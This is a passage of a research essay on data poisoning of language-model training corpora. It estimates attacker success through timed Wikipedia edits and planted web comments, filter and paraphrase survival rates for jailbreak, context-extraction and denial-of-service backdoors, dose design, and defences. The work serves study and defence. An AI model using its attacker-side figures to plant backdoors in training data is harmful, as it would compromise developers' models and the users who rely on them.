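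Larger models may learn harmful behaviour faster because they learn everything from fewer examples, or because their safety training is easier to undo. Bowen and colleagues suggest checking whether the trend with model size is stronger for harmful than for harmless behaviour. Their own data may show a similar pattern, since the trend was steeper for harmful answers than for political bias, which safety training opposes less directly. But the difference between the slopes, 0.063 and 0.040, is smaller than its likely error of about 0.026.

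## Choosing a poisoning rate that matches a realistic attacker

In most poisoning experiments, researchers put the poisoned examples directly into the training set. A real attacker has to place documents where a developer will collect them, and the developer's filters will remove some of them. The share of poisoned documents that reaches the training set can differ between attack objectives, so two backdoors that a model learns equally easily may require very different amounts of work from an attacker.

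### How much of Wikipedia an attacker could alter

Zhang and colleagues call their 0.1% poisoning rate practical because *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimates that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for a snapshot. Developers train on published snapshots of the whole encyclopedia because Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live pages. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever text is on a page when it is copied.

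Twice a month, a program copies English Wikipedia article by article, which takes nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about 30 minutes. Wikipedia doesn't publish the exact copying times, which adds roughly another half-hour of uncertainty, so they assumed that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the copy on average. In 18 months of edits, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

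A malicious edit fails if it is made after the copy or reverted before it. The researchers tested a range of timings and estimated that, with the best one, 6.5% of edits would end up in the copy. This estimate is conservative because they counted an edit as late if it missed the earliest possible copying time, and gave editors until the latest possible copying time to revert it.

The 6.5% figure is a success rate per edit. To alter 6.5% of the encyclopedia, an attacker would have to edit every article once. With about seven million articles, that means roughly 80 edits a second for a day, and Carlini and colleagues expect that rate limits and address bans would prevent anything close to it. At the same success rate, an attacker would need only about 3,850 edits to get 250 altered articles into the snapshot. For ethical reasons, the researchers made no edits and inferred reversion times from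 editors' comments.

Some non-English Wikipedias look easier to poison than the English one. Of 35 non-English editions, 22 had a higher estimated success rate than English, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the OLMo corpus. Zhang and colleagues multiplied this by 6.5%, the share of Wikipedia articles open to poisoning, and reported that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the whole corpus. This treats 6.5% of articles as 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which holds only if the attacker replaces the full text of articles of average length.

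The result also depends heavily on the corpus. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Altering 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would poison about 0.004% of the corpus, roughly one-sixtieth of 0.27%. The comparison is rough because one figure is a share of documents and the other is probably a share of tokens, and because developers often repeat Wikipedia text during training. Still, an attacker who could poison 0.1% of one corpus through Wikipedia might be able to poison far less of another.

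### How many planted comments reach the training data

Comment sections give an attacker access to many more sites. Graf and colleagues estimate, using a method they call HalfLife, that an attacker could poison about 0.13% of crawled pages through comments.

They looked for comment systems on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found them on 3.4%. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they took stored copies of pages and replaced existing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. The software that turns a web page into plain text kept 71.9% of these. Dolma 3's filters then removed most of the pages. Basic rules about length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8%, language checks passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, which makes 5.5% overall. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the estimate:

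0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

The filters seem to have rejected pages for reasons other than the planted comments. Even with their original comments, only 7.2% of pages passed. The pass rate for poisoned pages did not rise significantly when a language model rewrote the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters.

Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wants *n* poisoned pages in the corpus must try *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is the probability of inclusion. For 250 poisoned pages, that is about 190,000. But most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker would skip them. The chance of inclusion is about 4% on pages that do have one, so 250 successes would take around 6,300 comments.

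Other factors make the attack harder. In a larger sample, only about 23% of the pages with comments had forms that accepted posts without an account. The analysis also can't detect moderation or spam protection that doesn't show up in a page's code.

The target of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues' denial-of-service experiment, and it may be too low for comments. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens, while each poisoned document in that experiment had several hundred tokens of gibberish alone. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted text, but they tested belief manipulation, which, unlike a backdoor, has no trigger.

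Their analysis also rules out buying advertising space as a way to poison training data. They examined more than a million advertising slots in stored web pages and found no text advertisements, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code. Even when a browser ran the code, the text extracted from the page did not include the advertiser's text.

### The same percentage in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens

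Large developers now train models on trillions of tokens. The table shows how many poisoned documents an attacker would need at different poisoning rates in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, if each document is as long as those Souly and colleagues used.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15 billion | about 9 million |
| 0.001% | 150 million | about 89,000 |
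| 0.0001% | 15 million | about 8,900 |
| 0.0000028% | 420,000 | 250 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker would need more poisoned documents than English Wikipedia has articles. If the attacker used 50-token comments, 300 million of them would have to survive filtering. A result at this rate therefore applies to an attacker who probably doesn't exist for a corpus this large.

The opposite mistake is to be reassured when an attack fails at a low poisoning rate. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear denial-of-service effect at 0.0001%, which was 100,000 tokens in their corpus, or about 60 documents of this length. In the 15-trillion-token corpus, the same rate is about 8,900 documents, more than 35 times the number that planted this kind of backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. No one has tested either number of documents in a corpus that large, but if the count matters more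 than the rate, the failure at 0.0001% is no evidence that an attack with thousands of documents would fail.

Using the attacker's rate in a small experiment doesn't work either, because at 0.0000028%, a corpus of 100 billion tokens would contain only 2,800 poisoned tokens, less than two documents. To represent a large training run with a small experiment, researchers should usually keep the attacker's document count, even though the rate then looks unrealistically high.

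### Filters change the cost of each objective

If a model needs *N* poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, and a share *s* of the injected documents survives filtering, the attacker must inject *N*/*s* documents on average.

In a hypothetical example, a jailbreak backdoor and a context-extraction backdoor each need 1,000 documents in the training set. The developer's filters pass 5% of the harmful conversations used for the jailbreak and 50% of the repeated-prompt documents used for context extraction. The attacker must therefore inject 20,000 documents for the jailbreak and 2,000 for context extraction. An experiment that puts the poison straight into the training set would find that both attacks need 1,000 documents.

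The formula gives an average and treats each document's survival as independent. In practice, poisoned documents that share a format may all pass or all fail, so one rule could remove all of an attacker's documents.

Zhang and colleagues expect different filters to catch the poisoned documents for different attack objectives. A perplexity filter could catch gibberish, and a toxicity filter could catch some harmful conversations. Context-extraction and belief-manipulation documents are ordinary English and should get past most filters.

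Context extraction may be easier to catch than this suggests. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes a common filter that measures how much of a document repeats itself. Removing repetitive documents left 45.3% of a raw web crawl. Such a filter could remove a short document that is half prompt and half copy, though placing the same text in a longer page would make the repetition less obvious.

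Developers also have to apply the relevant filter. OLMo's developers did not filter Wikipedia for toxicity, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* found no perplexity filter in the published pipelines it reproduced. That study also ran earlier researchers' poisoned data through those pipelines, including conversations for a jailbreak backdoor. The poisoned data survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean originals. This suggests that triggers have little effect on what the filters remove, but it doesn't show that harmful conversations pass as easily as ordinary web pages, because the clean originals in the jailbreak set were the same kind of conversation.

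Whether poisoned text survives curation can depend more on small changes in form than on content. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested computer-generated text from a tool that traps AI crawlers in endless pages, and 16.4% of it survived. A trivial change in punctuation raised that to 91.9%. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an optimisation algorithm crafted the poison with no attempt to make it look natural, and a quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. A survival rate therefore depends on how the poison is written as well as on its objective.

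Even dedicated filters can miss poisoned fine-tuning examples that look ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 examples designed to extract private training data with 5,040 benign ones. Most of the filters tested found none of the poisoned examples. The best filter reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding every poisoned example and flagging nothing else.

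### Rewriting reverses the order

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects the four kinds of poison from Zhang and colleagues' study. They planted each kind in at least 250 pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

The last column of the table assumes that every objective needs 250 surviving documents, so it shows only the effect of rewriting.

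| Objective | What had to survive | Survival | Documents to inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% | about 21,000 |
| Context extraction | Exact repetition before and after the trigger | 1.0% | about 25,000 |
| Jailbreak | Trigger | 6.7% | about 3,700 |
| Belief manipulation | The claim | 65.3% | about 380 |

Context extraction, which looks ordinary to many filters, now requires the most poisoned documents, because paraphrasing destroys the exact copy it relies on. The jailbreak appears to require fewer than gibberish, but that estimate is too low. The harmful answer survived in 70.0% of documents and the trigger in only 6.7%, so at least nine out of ten surviving answers had lost their trigger. Training on those would teach the model to answer harmful questions without the trigger.

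These numbers apply only when the rewritten text replaces the original pages, because a developer who trains on both would keep the poison in the originals.

Filtering can also lower the poison count without changing the poisoning rate. If *c* is the share of clean text that survives, then for small amounts of poison

rate after filtering ≈ rate before filtering × *s*/*c*.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that an imitation of the RefinedWeb filtering pipeline kept 13% of a raw crawl. If the filter also keeps 13% of the poisoned documents, the poisoning rate stays the same, but the attacker loses 87% of those documents. When an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, even a filter that can't distinguish poison from clean text forces the attacker to plant nearly eight times as many.

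### How to choose the doses for an experiment

The choice of poisoning rate should start with a specific attacker. Someone who edits public pages can reach pretraining data, while a contractor who writes training examples can reach SFT data. If 200 contractors write equal shares of 100,000 examples, one dishonest contractor controls 500 of them, or 0.5%. That share is small, but 500 examples is well above the few dozen that can plant a jailbreak backdoor during fine-tuning.

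Next, researchers should estimate how many poisoned examples the attacker could get into the training data. If an attacker can post 20,000 comments and each has a 4% chance of inclusion, about 800 will reach the training data. Researchers should test counts near that number, whatever the size of their corpus. If the poisoning rate might matter for the attacker's objective, as with belief manipulation or a trigger that people already use, they can put the same number of poisoned examples in two corpora of different sizes and check whether the attack is weaker in the larger one.

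Doses should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because nobody knows in advance whether a backdoor needs hundreds of documents or hundreds of thousands. For example, doses of 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 documents cover a hundredfold range. If the attack fails at 1,000 and works at 3,000, a test near 1,700 halves the remaining interval on that scale.

Testing several poisoning rates can also show that an effect has stopped growing. In Graf and colleagues' largest base model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text raised the preference for the attacker's product by 11.2 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, 18.7 at 0.01% and 19.0 at 0.1%. After SFT, the increases at those rates were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. Testing only 0.1% would not have shown that a hundredth as much poison had almost the same effect after SFT.

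The experiment should also include one test with far more poisoned documents than a realistic attacker could insert, to find out whether the attack is possible at all. If a jailbreak backdoor fails at 10,000 documents but works at a million, the number of poisoned documents it needs lies between the two. If it fails at both, adding more of the same documents may not help, and the researchers should examine the model, the design of the poison or the safety training.

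A very high poisoning rate changes the conditions of training. With poisoned documents like Souly and colleagues' and batches of two million tokens, a rate of 0.1% puts about one poisoned document in every batch, so the model has little time to forget the backdoor between the last poisoned document and the end of pretraining. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, they would be about 500 batches apart.

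Each dose needs several random seeds. If a backdoor fails in all three runs at some dose, the chance that it works at that dose could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%,

using the usual 95% bound. Five failures lower this to 45%. Researchers who can afford only one run per dose, like Hu and colleagues at their lower rates, can still see a large trend, but they can't locate a threshold.

Researchers should also test clean models with the trigger, and poisoned models with no trigger and with a similar but wrong one.

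The main measurement should come after the full post-training that a developer would use, but explaining a failure requires measurements at each earlier stage too. Testing only the base model can also understate an attack, as it would have for Hu and colleagues' command backdoor.

Finally, papers should report the number of documents, the number of poisoned tokens and the rate together. The same count can stand for very different amounts of text:

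| Poison | Tokens per document | Tokens in 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish documents | 1,680 | 420,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, declarations | about 200 | about 50,000 |
| Graf and colleagues, comments | about 50 | about 12,500 |

It isn't known whether the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens matters more. An experiment could test this by splitting the same number of poisoned tokens into a few long documents or many short ones.

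### When a high fixed rate makes sense

A poisoning rate of 0.1% can be realistic for a small model. In a corpus of 12 billion tokens, that rate amounts to roughly 7,100 documents, which a determined attacker might manage to insert.

Cost is another good reason, because each amount of poisoned data tested requires another pretraining run at every model size. If Zhang and colleagues had started with 250 documents and every attack had failed, they would have learned very little.

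Testing a high poisoning rate also helps bound how much poisoned data an attack needs. If the attack succeeds, it needs no more than the amount tested. If it fails with more poisoned data than any real attacker could supply, smaller attacks of the same design will probably fail too, at least on similar models. The jailbreak failure at 100 million tokens is therefore evidence that a smaller attack with those documents would fail on those models.

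A high poisoning rate is a poor way to compare attack objectives, because attacks that all succeed at that rate could still differ greatly in how much poisoned data they need. A developer may also dismiss a successful attack because the rate looks impossible to achieve, when a far lower one would have worked. Researchers can use a fixed high rate to find out which attacks are possible, then reduce the number of poisoned documents for each one that works.

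### What a defender should do with these numbers

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall, which means finding almost all of the poison. If *M* poisoned documents reach the filter and the backdoor needs *N*, the filter has to remove a fraction greater than 1 − *N*/*M*. With 10,000 poisoned documents, it has to remove more than 97.5% to stop a backdoor that needs 250, but just over half to stop one that needs 5,000.

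The recall a filter needs therefore depends on the attacker's objective. Hu and colleagues' rare-trigger backdoor almost disappeared in a single run with a tenth as much poison, so a filter that removed 90% of the poisoned documents might have had about the same effect. When the objective is to make the model produce gibberish, a few hundred documents can be enough, and the same filter would only force the attacker to place ten times as many.

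Developers can tolerate many false alarms if they delete whatever the filter flags. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens with 1,000 tokens per document has 15 billion documents. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the developer loses 15 million documents, a trivial share of the data. But nobody could read all the flagged documents to find 250 poisoned ones, so the developer may never learn that an attack took place, even if the filter protects the model.

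Checking where data comes from works the same way for every attack objective. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect 89.5% of them from well-timed edits. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before release. For comment sections, Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages with open forms, and compare crawls from different dates to find newly added text.

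These measures don't cover pages that the attacker owns. Most of the web also has no trusted earlier copy to compare against, and developers would lose useful text if they discarded every comment. They can still use provenance to limit how many documents any one source contributes, which directly limits how many poisoned documents the attacker can add.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs and test which ones still work at the end. This would provide evidence at a scale that outside researchers can't afford. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run, so a developer could probably include several doses and objectives at little extra cost. Each backdoor would need its own trigger. The developer should add some of the documents before filtering and others directly to the training set, to tell whether a backdoor failed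 because the filters removed its documents or because the model didn't learn it.

A test with a harmless backdoor can still understate or overstate the risk of jailbreaks. If a language-switching backdoor survives ordinary post-training, that may be only because the post-training data contained no examples that counteract it. A test closer to a jailbreak would train the model to refuse a harmless kind of request, such as writing limericks, and plant a trigger that makes it comply. The developer could then vary the number of limerick refusals in post-training and measure how many poisoned documents the backdoor needs to survive each amount.
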